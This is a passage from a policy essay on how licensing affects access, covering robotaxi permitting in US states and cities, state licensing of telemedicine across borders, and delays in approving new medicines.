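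Comparing San Antonio with San Diego gives a rough measure of the delay caused by California's permitting process. Texas is the more permissive state, and Waymo opened in San Antonio in February 2026, about three months after announcing driverless tests there. It opened in San Diego in September. Access was limited at first in both cities, and Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that anyone in either city could use the app from 14 October. California's process delayed the first rides by several months but may not have delayed general access, since Waymo's own caution kept access limited in San Antonio until the same day.

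Licensing also lets a regulator remove one operator and keep another. The CPUC approved expanded services for both Waymo and Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, on 10 August 2023. That October a Cruise car struck and dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and the DMV suspended Cruise's permits while Waymo kept operating. CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* lists Cruise's deployment permit as suspended. Without a way to suspend Cruise alone, officials might well have stopped every operator.

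D.C. has had no such path. Waymo said in March 2025 that it would launch there, and it had been testing with humans at the wheel. The law that allowed the testing required the city's transport department to recommend how to deploy driverless vehicles safely. Axios' *Why D.C. hasn't greenlit Waymo and other robotaxis* (2025) reported that the department's study was overdue and that Charles Allen, who chairs the relevant council committee, would not advance a bill without it. The city therefore had no standard for companies to meet.

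On 1 May 2026, Allen and two colleagues introduced the D.C. Council's *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026* (2026), which would set up a commercial programme in the transport department. That department had spent years failing to produce a permit for driverless testing. The law firm Sidley warns in *D.C. Council Proposes a Costly Path for Autonomous Vehicles* that high permit and operating costs and restrictions on operators may complicate deployment even if the bill passes. D.C. has only about 700,000 residents, so a fixed charge would be much larger per resident there than in California. The cyclists' association WABA (2026) praised the bill's caution, including its attention to fair access across the city's eight wards. *Hearing on D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits and Concerns* (Fischer and Reinstein, 2026) describes the public hearing on 13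 July.

### The states that say no are rich

The law is keeping robotaxis out of some of the richest places in the country. New York, Massachusetts and New Jersey are all among the ten states with the highest income per person, and income per person in D.C. is higher than in any state. If licensing by place concentrated access in wealthy areas, the states without permission would tend to be poor.

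This counts against the claim that safety licensing favours the rich, but it does not show that robotaxis reach the poor. Mississippi, which ranks last for income per person, has no statute and no Waymo service. Neighbouring Alabama is also poor and has no Waymo service, despite its permissive law. Waymo operates in eight states, including California and Colorado, which are rich, and Arizona, Georgia and Tennessee, where incomes are below the national average. It appears to choose large cities, and poor states tend to have fewer of those.

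Party politics explains the bans somewhat better than income does. Understanding AI points out that the five cities Waymo announced for driverless testing in November 2025 were all in Republican-governed Texas and Florida, while the places without a clear path were mostly Democratic. But the Democratic governors of California and Colorado have both supported autonomous vehicles.

State averages also don't show who is most affected by a lack of robotaxis. A well-off Manhattan resident can take an ordinary cab or the subway instead, but someone in suburban New Jersey who cannot drive has fewer alternatives. Disability groups have taken part in these debates for that reason, as the American Foundation for the Blind did with its *July 2026 Written Testimony on DC Autonomous Vehicle Law* (2026).

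### Who draws the line inside a city

Robotaxis rarely cover a whole city, let alone its suburbs, as CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026) points out. Waymo's Nashville service began with 60 of the city's roughly 500 square miles. In most states the company draws the boundary itself. In California it proposes an area for regulators to approve, then decides how much of that area to serve. Waymo had permission to operate in Sacramento from August 2026, but Sacramento was not among the cities it opened in September.

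Service areas can expand quickly once a company has permission to operate. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reported that Waymo would expand in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area within a week in October. Three of the five areas are in California, so the state's system of approving areas in advance did not stop Waymo from expanding there at the same time as elsewhere.

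It is not yet clear whether those boundaries favour richer neighbourhoods, although California collects data that could answer the question. In 2020 the CPUC ordered companies to report the time, date and census tract of each trip. A census tract is a small area, typically with about 4,000 residents, for which the government publishes income figures. But Streetsblog California (2020) noted that companies could ask the CPUC to redact the data, though the CPUC could refuse. Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, found that the published reports were highly redacted because of companies' confidentiality claims, leaving only monthly totals for the whole state visible.

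Waymo completed 13.8 million trips in California between August 2023 and December 2025, and its cars had a passenger aboard for only about 54% of the miles they drove. A robotaxi earns nothing while empty, so an operator has a reason to prefer areas where the next customer is close by. Abdelhalim also found that average trips had grown longer since mid-2025, probably because Waymo had expanded into less dense suburbs and onto freeways. The share of miles with a passenger held steady at 55% to 57%, so expansion into the suburbs has not obviously made the service less efficient. But suburbs can be rich or poor, and the totals don't distinguish them.

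A modelling study suggests what is at stake. UC ITS's *Robo-taxis Are Likely to Increase Job Accessibility, especially Among Low-Income Households*, a University of California policy brief, estimates how much a worker gains when robotaxis join the existing ways of reaching a job. It uses a measure called the logsum, which puts a dollar value on a person's whole set of options. In a simplified version, each option has a cost that combines fare, time and inconvenience, and the value of the set is:

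5 × ln(sum of e^(−cost/5) over all options)

The $5 figure represents how much individual tastes vary. Suppose a robotaxi trip costs $15 on this scale. A worker whose only option was a slow bus journey costing $20 gains about $6.60 per trip, while a worker who could drive the same journey for $8 gains only about $1.10. Households without good transport therefore gain most, if a robotaxi will pick them up and they can afford it. The study's result is a prediction about a service that competes on time and price, not an observation of where Waymo's cars go.

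Price can also divide people within the served area. In June 2026 Waymo launched a $29.99 monthly membership that gives frequent riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix priority pickups, Quartz reported. No licence required Waymo to offer this membership.

### Safety grounds and job protection

Evidence of safety can satisfy a rule meant to prevent accidents, but not one meant to protect drivers' jobs. Opponents of robotaxis have argued on both grounds, sometimes in the same speech, and both arguments deserve a fair hearing.

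In its legal challenge to Waymo's permit, San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, cited almost 600 reports of driverless cars interfering with streets and said that cars had blocked public transit lines. It complained that the CPUC neither investigated the incidents nor limited the service in response. The city lost, and Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion* explains that Waymo's application met the requirements the commission had set earlier. The ruling settled whether the commission acted lawfully, not whether its requirements were good enough.

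Later incidents have sustained the complaint. The D.C. bill cites news reports about Waymo's response to a San Francisco power cut in December 2025 and about robotaxis illegally passing stopped school buses. In the summer of 2026, a group of Waymo cars in San Francisco sat in gridlock until their batteries ran out. The California Senate Committee on Transportation's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes a state bill that would respond to such problems by requiring remote assistants, local incident technicians, emergency procedures and manual override systems. Such rules raise compliance costs but let the service run.

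Crash figures support allowing driverless taxis. Waymo compared its cars with human drivers over 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026 and found 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries. Traffic safety experts had told Understanding AI that the company's earlier research was credible. A total ban is hard to defend on those numbers, because keeping robotaxis out probably leads to more injuries. However, the crash figures don't measure the disruption San Francisco objects to, since injury counts seldom include a stopped car that blocks a bus for ten minutes.

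At a Boston hearing in July 2025, councillor Enrique Pepén said his main concern was "the loss of jobs and livelihoods of so many people". The next day his colleague Erin Murphy announced a measure requiring a human safety operator in every autonomous vehicle. The Teamsters, a union that represents many drivers, backed a Massachusetts bill with the same requirement. In Washington state, a Teamsters representative argued for keeping a human operator whatever the level of automation. A requirement that applies however safe the cars become can't be purely a safety rule.

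Understanding AI concludes that such opponents want to prevent robotaxis altogether, so no technical compromise will win them over. That seems right about a permanent operator requirement, but less fair as a description of everyone who supports one. Drivers who lose their income suffer a large and certain loss, while most riders gain a little convenience, and elected councillors are supposed to weigh the two. Some supporters asked only for time and consultation. Still, the requirement would protect drivers by denying the service to every rider, including those who cannot drive and have few alternatives, and it would pay displaced drivers nothing if the law later changed.

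In other places the motive is harder to identify. New York's obstacle is a general traffic rule requiring drivers to keep a hand on the wheel. In D.C., council member Janeese Lewis George said, "I don't think our city is ready for Waymo at this moment." City Journal, which wants robotaxis there, objects that such fears are not tied to any standard that Waymo could meet. *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?* (Carney, 2026) blames lawyers who profit from crashes. Allen told Axios that he had met trial lawyers and safety advocates, but the evidence that lawyers are the main obstacle is much weaker than the public record of union testimony.

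### One federal rule instead of 51

A company that faces a different rule in every state has good reason to want a single national one. In August 2026 the American Trucking Associations backed the Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act, which Guthrie (2026) describes in *ATA backs bill to preserve universal vehicle safety regulations* as a way to keep vehicle safety rules consistent across states.

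Uniform vehicle standards would not necessarily open any new city to robotaxis. New York's rule concerns a driver's hand on the wheel, and the Massachusetts guidance and D.C.'s testing rules concern a person in the vehicle. All of them could remain in force under a law about how cars are built. To remove them, Congress would have to override state rules on who or what may drive.

Such a law could create access in at most 23 jurisdictions, and probably in only a handful at first. It would not expand access in the 20 permissive states that Waymo had not entered. The effects would probably resemble those in California, where state law gives cities almost no authority over robotaxis and the CPUC approved Waymo's service over San Francisco's objections. Residents got the taxis, but the officials who had to deal with blocked bus lanes could not set conditions on the service. A national law could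 do the same in Boston and New York unless Congress left cities some power over traffic and emergency access.

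## Licence for the practitioner: telemedicine across state lines

A US doctor who treats a patient by video generally needs a licence from the state where the patient is during the call. Someone who lives in New Jersey can cross the river to Philadelphia to see a doctor licensed only in Pennsylvania, but that doctor may not treat them by video at home. Some patients therefore drive just over the state line, park, and take the call in the car. *Regulation and Compliance in Telemedicine*, a viewpoint article, calls this the "telemedicine parking lot phenomenon". The rule also applies to temporary stays, so a doctor licensed only in New York can't treat a regular patient by video while the patient is away at college in California.

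Robotaxi companies choose among markets of millions of people, but a doctor may have only one patient in another state. *MacDonald v. President of the New Jersey State Board of Medical Examiners* (Hardiman, 2026), a federal appeals court opinion, describes J.A., a New Jersey teenager whom the Massachusetts cancer specialist Shannon MacDonald treated when he was 18 months old. J.A. has a scan every year because his cancer often returns. If a scan shows something abnormal, MacDonald is not allowed to advise him by video without a New Jersey licence.

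### What a second licence costs

Few states accept each other's medical licences. *Medical licensing requirements* (Garvey, 2026), an American Medical Association guide, advises doctors to allow at least two months to get a new one, but a doctor writing in City Journal waited five months for an Ohio licence that cost $308.50. *Accelerating Access* (Freer, 2022) reported a Houston cancer centre executive's complaint that the process could take up to ten months.

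In Maryland, most of the delay can come before the state board sees the application. The Maryland Board of Physicians' *Physician Licensure Information* gives an average processing time of less than 20 days for an application with no problems, but applicants must first have a separate organisation compile a verified file of their credentials, which can take several months. They pay $310 to apply, up to $480 for the licence and $512 each time they renew it.

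Most states belong to the Interstate Medical Licensure Compact, which gives doctors a faster way to get licences in other states. *Application Cost*, from the compact commission (IMLCC), lists a $700 charge plus each state's own fee. A Philadelphia doctor who wanted licences in New Jersey ($805), Delaware ($430) and Maryland ($790) would pay $2,725 in all. That is about $9 per patient for a doctor with 300 patients in those states, and about $900 per patient for a doctor with three. First licences from every jurisdiction listed would cost roughly $17,000, before renewals.

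State licensing is the greatest burden for specialists whose patients are scattered across the country, and the smallest for busy practices near a state border. Patients with rare conditions are the most likely to lose access to care, because few doctors can treat them and each may have only one or two patients in a given state.

### What happened when states lifted the rule

In March 2020 the COVID-19 pandemic made in-person visits dangerous, and all 50 states and Washington, D.C., issued emergency orders that let out-of-state clinicians treat their residents remotely, on terms that varied by state. According to the plaintiffs in the MacDonald case, New Jersey let out-of-state doctors treat existing patients without a licence, waived application fees and licensed qualified applicants within 24 hours. If that is right, New Jersey was able to cut a licensing process of about three months to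 a day.

Two studies used data from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, to measure how much patients used telehealth across state lines after licensing rules were waived. In *Interstate Telehealth Use By Medicare Beneficiaries Before And After COVID-19 Licensure Waivers*, Andino, Zhu and colleagues (2022) took a random 20% sample of people in traditional Medicare and compared the state of the patient's address with the state of the clinician's practice. The sample had a median of 1,611 out-of-state telehealth visits per quarter from 2017 to 2019, and 171,754 in the second quarter of 2020.

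That is a hundredfold increase, but in-state telehealth grew even faster. The out-of-state share of telehealth visits fell from 8% before the pandemic to 5% in 2020, and out-of-state telehealth made up only 0.8% of all outpatient visits that year. If licensing had been the main obstacle to telehealth, the out-of-state share should have risen when states removed it. The 8% figure is a weak baseline, however, because so few people used telehealth before 2020.

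*Receipt of Out-of-State Telemedicine Visits Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (Mehrotra, Huskamp and colleagues, 2022) covered everyone in traditional Medicare from January to June 2021, when most waivers were still in force. Of 8.4 million patients who had a telemedicine visit, 422,547 had at least one with a clinician in another state. The table gives rates by group, calculated from the study's counts. Medicaid is the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and some Medicare patients have both.

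| Medicare patients with a telemedicine visit, January to June 2021 | Share with an out-of-state visit |
|---|---|
| All | 5.0% |
| Living in a rural community | 7.8% |
| Living elsewhere | 4.3% |
| Also enrolled in Medicaid | 3.2% |
| Not enrolled in Medicaid | 5.7% |

Rural patients were 1.8 times as likely as others to use an out-of-state clinician, while patients on Medicaid were little more than half as likely as the rest. Lifting the licence requirement therefore seems to have helped rural patients more than poor ones. One plausible reason is that each state runs its own Medicaid programme, and an out-of-state doctor may not be enrolled in it. The table includes only people who had a telemedicine visit, so the rural figure leaves out residents who had no usable connection.

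Most patients who used telemedicine across state lines saw clinicians nearby. People living within 15 miles of a border made up a third of telemedicine patients but 57% of out-of-state visits. Washington, D.C., had the highest share of out-of-state visits, at 38.5%, and 92% of those were with clinicians in Maryland or Virginia. California had the lowest share, at 1.0%. In about 63% of out-of-state visits, the patient had seen the clinician in person within roughly the previous two years.

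Cancer care was an exception to the local pattern. Nearly 10% of telemedicine visits for cancer were out of state, as were 13% of telemedicine visits to assess organ transplants, compared with 4.2% of those to primary care clinicians. These out-of-state visits are few, but they serve the patients who would find it hardest to get the same care nearby.

Both studies relied on home addresses, which miss people who are travelling. Shah, Mehrotra and Bressman (2025), in *Prevalence of interstate telehealth comparing internet protocol and home address*, examined about 150,000 primary care video visits at one Philadelphia-based health system between May 2020 and September 2021. The share of visits that were out of state was 10.1% by home address and 19.2% by the location of the patient's internet connection. The health system is close to two other states, so the national figure is probably much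 lower than 19%, but the true rate in Medicare may well have been above 5%. Because patients travel, a doctor who relies on the address on file can break the law without knowing it.

### What happened when the waivers ended

States let their waivers lapse at different times, so researchers can do better than a before-and-after comparison. In *Expiration of State Licensure Waivers and Out-of-State Telemedicine Relationships*, Bressman, Werner and colleagues (2023) used claims from the insurer Elevance Health to compare three states whose waivers expired in mid-2021 (Colorado, Maine and Wisconsin) with five that kept theirs for at least another year (California, Georgia, Indiana, New Hampshire and New York). They identified 55,845 pairs of patients and out-of-state clinicians who had met at least twice, including once by telemedicine, while every state had a waiver, and checked which pairs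 had any visit in the year from July 2021.

Where the waiver had expired, the odds of another visit were 24% lower, after adjusting for distance, the patient's age and other differences. If 60% of the pairs would otherwise have continued, that reduction would lower the share to about 53%. Among pairs more than 200 miles apart, the odds were 35% lower. The odds of a telemedicine visit fell by 10% and those of an in-person visit by 27%, so patients did not switch to office visits.

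That last result is odd, because the waivers never governed visits to the doctor's office. Bressman and colleagues conclude that patients tended to stop seeing the doctor altogether, which is plausible if an annual trip was only worthwhile alongside regular video calls. The two groups of states could also have differed in ways the adjustments missed. In the states whose waivers expired, 60% of pairs were more than 500 miles apart, compared with 40% in the others.

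The end of a waiver should not affect clinicians who already held a licence in the patient's state, and these clinicians had no extra loss of visits. This supports the view that the licence rule caused the loss among other clinicians. But only 262 patient-clinician pairs with an already licensed clinician were in states where waivers had expired, too few to rule out a modest drop. Relationships with mental health practitioners also showed no extra loss.

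Telemedicine across state lines continued after it became illegal again. Bressman and colleagues suggest that many clinicians were unaware of the change, and Shah and colleagues note that states rarely enforce the duty to check a patient's location. The estimated effect of restoring the licence rule therefore reflects a rule that many people did not follow. Strict enforcement would probably have cut off more patients.

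### Broadband, payment and existing ties

When licensing rules changed in March 2020, patients were also avoiding clinics, and Medicare began paying for many more remote visits. In *Updated Medicare FFS Telehealth Trends by Beneficiary Characteristics, Visit Specialty, and State*, Samson, Couture and colleagues (2023) credited Medicare's changes with keeping telehealth use in 2021 far above pre-pandemic levels. *From Expansion to Expiration*, a review of 19 studies, found that the biggest benefit for rural and disadvantaged patients came from Medicare dropping its geographic limits on payment. Even when a doctor may lawfully call a patient, they have little reason to do so if they can't bill for it.

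Out-of-state telehealth tended to be more common in states whose residents already got more of their in-person care in other states. Andino and colleagues measured how closely several state characteristics tracked the share of visits that were out-of-state telehealth, on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match). The share of in-person care that residents already got in other states scored 0.94, median household income 0.34, household broadband 0.10 and the rural share of the population 0.03.

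Broadband may still matter despite its low score, because a state average hides the households that have no connection. Koumpias, Fleming and Lin (2024), in *Association of licensure and relationship requirement waivers*, found a digital divide between urban and rural areas even within metropolitan regions. Other barriers are harder to identify. CIDRAP's *Race, geography defined telemedicine use early in pandemic, data reveal* reports that Black and Hispanic Medicare patients tended to live in areas with high telemedicine use, yet were less likely than white patients to receive it after researchers controlled for geography and demographics.

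Koumpias and colleagues studied about two million commercially insured people who had received mental health care in three Midwestern metropolitan areas that straddle state borders. All the patients had been diagnosed with COVID-19, so they may not be typical. Before the licence waivers, telehealth made up less than 1% of the mental health care these patients received from out-of-state clinicians. After the waivers, its share rose by 14 percentage points. Every state acted at about the same time, so this estimate can't separate the effect of the waivers from that of the pandemic.

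Some of the states had also dropped a rule that a clinician must already know a patient before treating them remotely, but Illinois had not. Comparing states that dropped the rule with those that kept it gives a cleaner test. Dropping the rule had no detectable effect among new patients, whom it was meant to help, but established patients moved more of their out-of-state visits online.

So the waivers mostly let people keep seeing doctors they already had. That is useful, but much less so than the hoped-for benefit of letting a patient in a town without a psychiatrist find one anywhere in the country. A permanent change may do more, because a clinic is unlikely to hire staff or advertise in another state under an emergency order that could end in a month.

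### Recognising another state's licence

States have tried several ways of making licences portable, and they differ in how much of the cost they remove.

| Route | What a practitioner needs to treat patients in five more states |
|---|---|
| Ordinary licensing | Five applications, five sets of checks and five fees |
| Interstate Medical Licensure Compact (doctors) | One set of checks, then five licences and five fees, plus $700 |
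| PSYPACT (psychologists) | One authorisation that covers telehealth in every member state |
| Nurse Licensure Compact | One multistate licence |
| Universal recognition | No new licence in a state that has adopted it |

The Interstate Medical Licensure Compact began operating in 2017. A doctor must apply through a home state where they live, practise or are employed. The home state verifies their qualifications, runs a background check and issues a letter of qualification. The doctor then picks other member states, pays their fees, and receives a separate full licence from each. These states rely on the home state's checks, much as medicines regulators rely on one another's, but each keeps its own power to discipline doctors.

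By October 2026, 44 states, D.C. and Guam had joined, and 41 of the states were issuing licences, according to CompHealth's *Credentialing & Licensing* (2026). In the year to March 2025, doctors waited an average of 37 days for the letter and another 20 for their licences (IMLCC, 2025). That total of 57 days is hardly better than the two months Garvey suggests for an ordinary application. The main saving comes after the first extra state, because one letter covers several states. But 62% of applicants obtained only one or two licences, while 14% obtained seven or more.

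More than 49,000 doctors had used the compact by mid-2025, about 4% of the country's 1.2 million. IMLCC's *Interstate Medical Licensure Compact FY2025 Annual Report* puts the compact's share of new doctors' licences in member states at 37% in 2024. A licence doesn't guarantee service to underserved areas. The report gives the share of doctors who intend to provide it as 54% in one place and 20% in another, and neither figure shows how many did.

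In *Access to Care and Physician-Practice Growth after the Interstate Medical Licensure Compact*, Deyo, Ghosh and Plemmons (2023) compared states before and after they joined the compact, using states that joined at other times as a control. They found a 3% increase in out-of-state practices among doctors whose main state was a member. The effect is small, and it is based on practice locations recorded by Medicare's administrators, so it may miss doctors who only make video calls.

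PSYPACT, the compact for psychologists, is closer to mutual recognition. A psychologist who qualifies gets a single authorisation to treat patients remotely in all member states, instead of getting a licence and paying a fee in each one. This suits therapists whose clients move between states or are scattered across several. The Nurse Licensure Compact follows the same principle through a multistate licence, which its commission, ICNLCA, administers.

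Even a licence valid in every state may change little. In *Labor Supply Effects of Occupational Regulation* (2016), Christina DePasquale and Kevin Stange used records on more than 1.8 million nurses and other health workers to study states that joined the nurse compact at different times. They found no increase in nurses' work or mobility, even in counties next to another member state. Most nurses in that period worked in person, and a licence was probably a small part of the cost of taking a job elsewhere. The result is weaker evidence about remote care, where the licence may be the main barrier between a nurse and a patient.

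Universal recognition goes furthest, because a state accepts licences from any other state without requiring a new one. NBER's *Universal Occupational Licensing Recognition and Healthcare Access* describes a study by Yun taek Oh and Morris Kleiner that tried to separate its effect from that of the doctors' compact. In the states that adopted universal recognition, more people had a personal doctor and fewer went without care because of cost. *Cato Institute report*, a summary by CLEAR, an association of regulators, adds that the study covered seven states between 2018 and 2023, that older adults benefited most, and that there was no increase in doctors moving to those states.

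If doctors didn't move, the gains must have come some other way, such as from doctors across the border or on video. That would fit the idea that recognition helps people reach existing doctors, though it can't increase the national supply. But the period includes the pandemic, when nearly every state waived its rules, and seven states is a small sample for a general claim.

Recognition can also be selective. Maryland offers a quicker licence to doctors from D.C. and Virginia, but limits the Virginia arrangement to graduates of American medical schools. These neighbours supply most of each other's cross-border care, so a regional deal can reach many patients without a national agreement. Maryland still charges the full fee, so cost remains a problem for doctors with few patients there.

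### Quality, discipline and the case for local boards

State medical boards investigate complaints and can suspend or revoke a doctor's licence. Andino and colleagues list three objections to letting out-of-state doctors practise without a local licence: disciplining them is more complicated, large national practices could take the most profitable patients from local clinicians, and a distant doctor may have no way to admit a patient to a nearby hospital if something goes wrong.

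The first objection is a reason to give the patient's state some authority over the doctor, but not to repeat the same credential checks in every state. The compact provides that authority, since CompHealth explains that a doctor licensed through it comes under the board of the state where the patient is. A state could get the same authority through a short registration in which the doctor accepts its jurisdiction. Arizona has gone further than most states in this direction, with a 2021 law that permanently lets out-of-state clinicians treat patients there by telehealth.

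The concern about local hospitals is stronger, but a licence doesn't solve it, because a New Jersey licence doesn't help a doctor in Boston admit a patient in Newark. That concern matters least for patients like J.A., who have local doctors and want a specialist's opinion. The worry about losing profitable patients is mainly about protecting local clinics. It isn't frivolous, because those clinics may keep a rural area's only emergency care going, but a safety licence is a clumsy way to fund them.

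Evidence about harm is thin. The waiver studies counted visits but didn't measure health outcomes. The compact's annual report offers a partial check. Since 2017, boards had taken 200 disciplinary actions against 87 of the more than 45,000 doctors who had used the compact, about one in 500. Those doctors faced more than two actions each on average, and the commission notified every affected board, so discipline in one state seems to carry over to others. Home states had also withdrawn 61 of about 98,000 letters of qualification as invalid.

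These figures suggest that states can rely on each other's checks, but they are a poor guide to the safety of looser rules. The compact accepts only doctors with an unrestricted licence who meet its other requirements, and it turns down 7% of applicants, so its doctors should be safer than average. Many harmed patients also never complain, and the report doesn't compare these doctors with others.

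According to *Impact of state telehealth policies on telehealth use among patients*, the AMA wants doctors to hold a licence in the patient's state but encourages states to make exceptions for patients who already have an established clinician. The Federation of State Medical Boards adopted a policy in 2022 that would let patients who are temporarily in another state continue their care by telehealth. These exceptions would cover most visits the waivers made possible, since most were with a clinician the patient had already met, but they would not help patients looking for a new specialist.

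### The court challenges

MacDonald, J.A. and others sued New Jersey, arguing chiefly that its licence requirement violates their First Amendment right to free speech. They say an ordinary New Jersey licence costs $550 and takes three months, while the compact costs $700 and takes "weeks". The $700 appears to exclude New Jersey's own fee, which would raise the total to about $1,500.

On 31 August 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled for New Jersey, but Judge Hardiman, who wrote the opinion, accepted much of the plaintiffs' argument. He agreed that a doctor's advice is speech and that a law requiring a licence to give a diagnosis restricts speech because of its content. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to such laws, and few survive it. Hardiman also rejected the state's argument that its law mainly regulates medical conduct and affects speech only incidentally.

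New Jersey won because medical licensing has a long history. Hardiman relied on Supreme Court decisions that allow a less demanding test for types of speech regulation with a long tradition, such as trademark law, and concluded that the state's medical licensing law passed. The court also dismissed the plaintiffs' other constitutional claims. Stainton (2026), in *Out-of-state doctors need NJ license to treat residents here via telehealth*, reported the court's view that the law does not place substantial burdens on doctors. That view is easier to accept for one licence than for the dozens that a specialist with a national practice might need.

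A similar challenge to California's law is before the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states. The plaintiffs include a patient and Sean McBride, a New York cancer specialist who wants to advise patients before and after they travel for treatment. At the April 2026 hearing, their lawyer relied on a recent Supreme Court decision against Colorado's ban on "gay conversion therapy" (Clough 2026, *'Gay Conversion' Ruling Nixes Telehealth Ban, 9th Circ. Told*). The judges focused their questions on the First Amendment, according to *Can California silence a doctor-patient phone call?* by the Pacific Legal Foundation, which represents the plaintiffs. The foundation still listed the case as active in July.

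A ruling against California would conflict with the Third Circuit's and make Supreme Court review more likely. Its practical effect might still be limited, because the plaintiffs in the New Jersey case asked only to give diagnoses and advice. A free-speech victory on those terms would help a specialist who wants to interpret a former patient's scan, but it would not clearly let the specialist prescribe a drug.

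## Approval of the product: how late new medicines arrive

Almost every country requires a company to get a regulator's approval before it sells a new medicine. Only the maker usually applies for that approval, so a patient who needs an unapproved medicine has less recourse than a doctor, who can apply for a licence in the next state. Researchers use the term "drug lag" for the delay between a medicine's first appearance anywhere and its arrival in a given country.

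New medicines reach poorer countries years later than richer ones. Wouters and Kuha (2024), in *Low- and middle-income countries experienced delays accessing new essential medicines, 1982–2024*, tracked launches in 75 markets. They covered most of the drugs on the World Health Organization's (WHO) list of essential medicines that first came into use from 1982. The median wait after a medicine's first launch was 2.7 years in high-income countries, 4.5 in upper-middle-income countries, 6.9 in lower-middle-income countries and 8.0 in low-income countries, according to Healthcare Economist's *How long does it take for new pharmaceuticals to reach* (2024). The gap between richer and poorer countries has barely changed over time.

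Licensing could produce this pattern, because the maker must recover the cost of each country's approval in that country. Low prices, weak health systems or patents could also produce it. The oldest research on drug lag concerns a wealthy country.

### When the United States was late

Until 1962 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had 180 days to block a new drug if the maker had not shown that it was safe. Congress then removed the time limit, gave the FDA control over clinical trials and required proof that a drug worked. The thalidomide disaster helped these changes pass. Thousands of mothers, many of them in Europe, had taken the drug during pregnancy and had babies with severe deformities. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the US market under the older law.

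Wardell (1973), in *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain*, compared the two countries over the following decade and found that nearly four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States. That count doesn't measure how much the extra drugs helped patients. Britain also had more harm from new drugs, as one would expect, since it let more of them in.

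In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Peltzman (1973) asked whether American consumers had gained from the 1962 law. He first estimated how many new drugs the country would have had without it, using data from 1948 to 1962 to predict each year's number from recent prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The estimate for the years after 1962 was about 41 new chemical entities a year. The actual average fell from 41.5 a year before the law to 16.1 after it. Peltzman then weighed the lost benefit of the missing drugs against the money patients no longer wasted on useless ones, and estimated the net loss as equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

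The prediction rests on only 15 years of data, but it can be checked against Britain. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, so something specific to the United States had changed. The estimate of the cost to consumers is less certain. Peltzman left the law's effects on safety, which the public had been worried about, out of this paper. In 1977 the political scientist Seidman described the policy community's reception of such studies as "exceedingly chilly", and observed that nobody could know the risks or the benefits precisely.

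Peltzman also noticed that most British drugs came from firms with large American sales, so the US law may have reduced the number of new drugs in Britain too. A strict licence in the largest market can leave every country with fewer medicines, which reduces access without concentrating it.

The American lag lasted for decades. *The drug lag*, an update covering 1977 to 1987, found that the United States trailed Britain by an average of 1.9 years in both halves of the period. The lag was 5.1 years for respiratory drugs and less than a year for drugs against infections. A 1992 review, *The drug lag issue*, reported that most studies found long delays in the United States, Sweden and Norway and the shortest delays in Britain and West Germany. Poverty can't explain the differences among these countries, so strict regulation is a much more likely cause.

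The United States now usually gets new drugs first. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and spend the money on reviewers. American law also lets companies set their own launch prices, which makes the country the most profitable place to start.

### Waiting for the application

*Review times for new drugs and submission delays among the FDA* (Papanicolas, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) measures submission lag and review lag separately in five rich jurisdictions. It covers 241 drugs that the FDA or the European Medicines Agency (EMA) approved between 2014 and 2018, with follow-up through 2022. The table uses the detailed figures in Craven (2026), a news report on the study.

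| Regulator | Share of the 241 drugs approved | Median submission lag (months) | Median review lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 98% | 0 | 9.6 |
| European Union | 85% | 0.6 | 14.1 |
| Canada | 71% | 7.9 | 11.4 |
| Australia | 63% | 18.5 | 11.6 |
| Japan | 49% | 9.6 | 9.2 |

Australia's regulator took only two months longer than the FDA to review a typical drug, but drug makers applied to it a year and a half later than they applied to the FDA. Review times at the five regulators differ by up to about five months, while submission lags differ by up to 18.5 months.

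Makers also sought approval about six months earlier for drugs of moderate or high therapeutic value than for drugs of low value. Australia received applications for 87% of the more valuable drugs and 54% of the rest. Drugs that add little to existing treatment are therefore overrepresented among the medicines a rich country lacks.

Licensing is still partly responsible for these delays, because preparing an application is a compliance cost, and a company may not think a small market worth the trouble early on. In middle-income countries the maker often faces more steps. *Accessibility of Biologic Drugs in Morocco* explains that the national agency may treat American or European approval as evidence but makes its own decision, and the medicine then goes through a separate pricing step. *Extent and causes of the collapse in the registration of innovative medications*, a study of Lebanon, lists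 slow regulators, pricing policies, too few qualified staff and unattractive markets among the interacting causes of delay.

The lag is shorter for vaccines but still unequal. *Global disparities in regulatory approval of prophylactic vaccines, 2005–2024* reports that the median delay after a vaccine's first approval was 471 days in low-income countries, nearly twice the delay in high-income countries. International agencies buy many vaccines in bulk for poor countries, which probably gives manufacturers a reason to apply there sooner.

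Drugmakers never apply for approval of some medicines in some countries. Lower-middle- and low-income countries that host a drug's trials are less likely than richer hosts to authorise it within five years of FDA approval, according to a study described by AJMC (2025). The Access to Medicine Foundation found that nearly half of essential medicines remain unregistered in the countries with the highest burden of disease, Health Policy Watch reports. Most drugmakers have a policy of seeking approval only where they run trials, and they run few trials in low-income countries.

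The best breakdown for sub-Saharan Africa is a decade old. *Speeding Access to Vaccines and Medicines in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Ahonkhai, Martins and colleagues, 2016) covers 205 products that international agencies could buy for poor countries. It typically took four to seven years to get from the first application anywhere to approval in the last of 20 African countries. After a strict regulator or the WHO had approved a product, African regulators took another one to two years.

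Even here, the submission lag was longer than the review. The median gap between the first and last applications for a new drug was 52 months, and 78 months for the eight vaccines studied. These gaps are for the last country to receive an application, so the typical country waited less.

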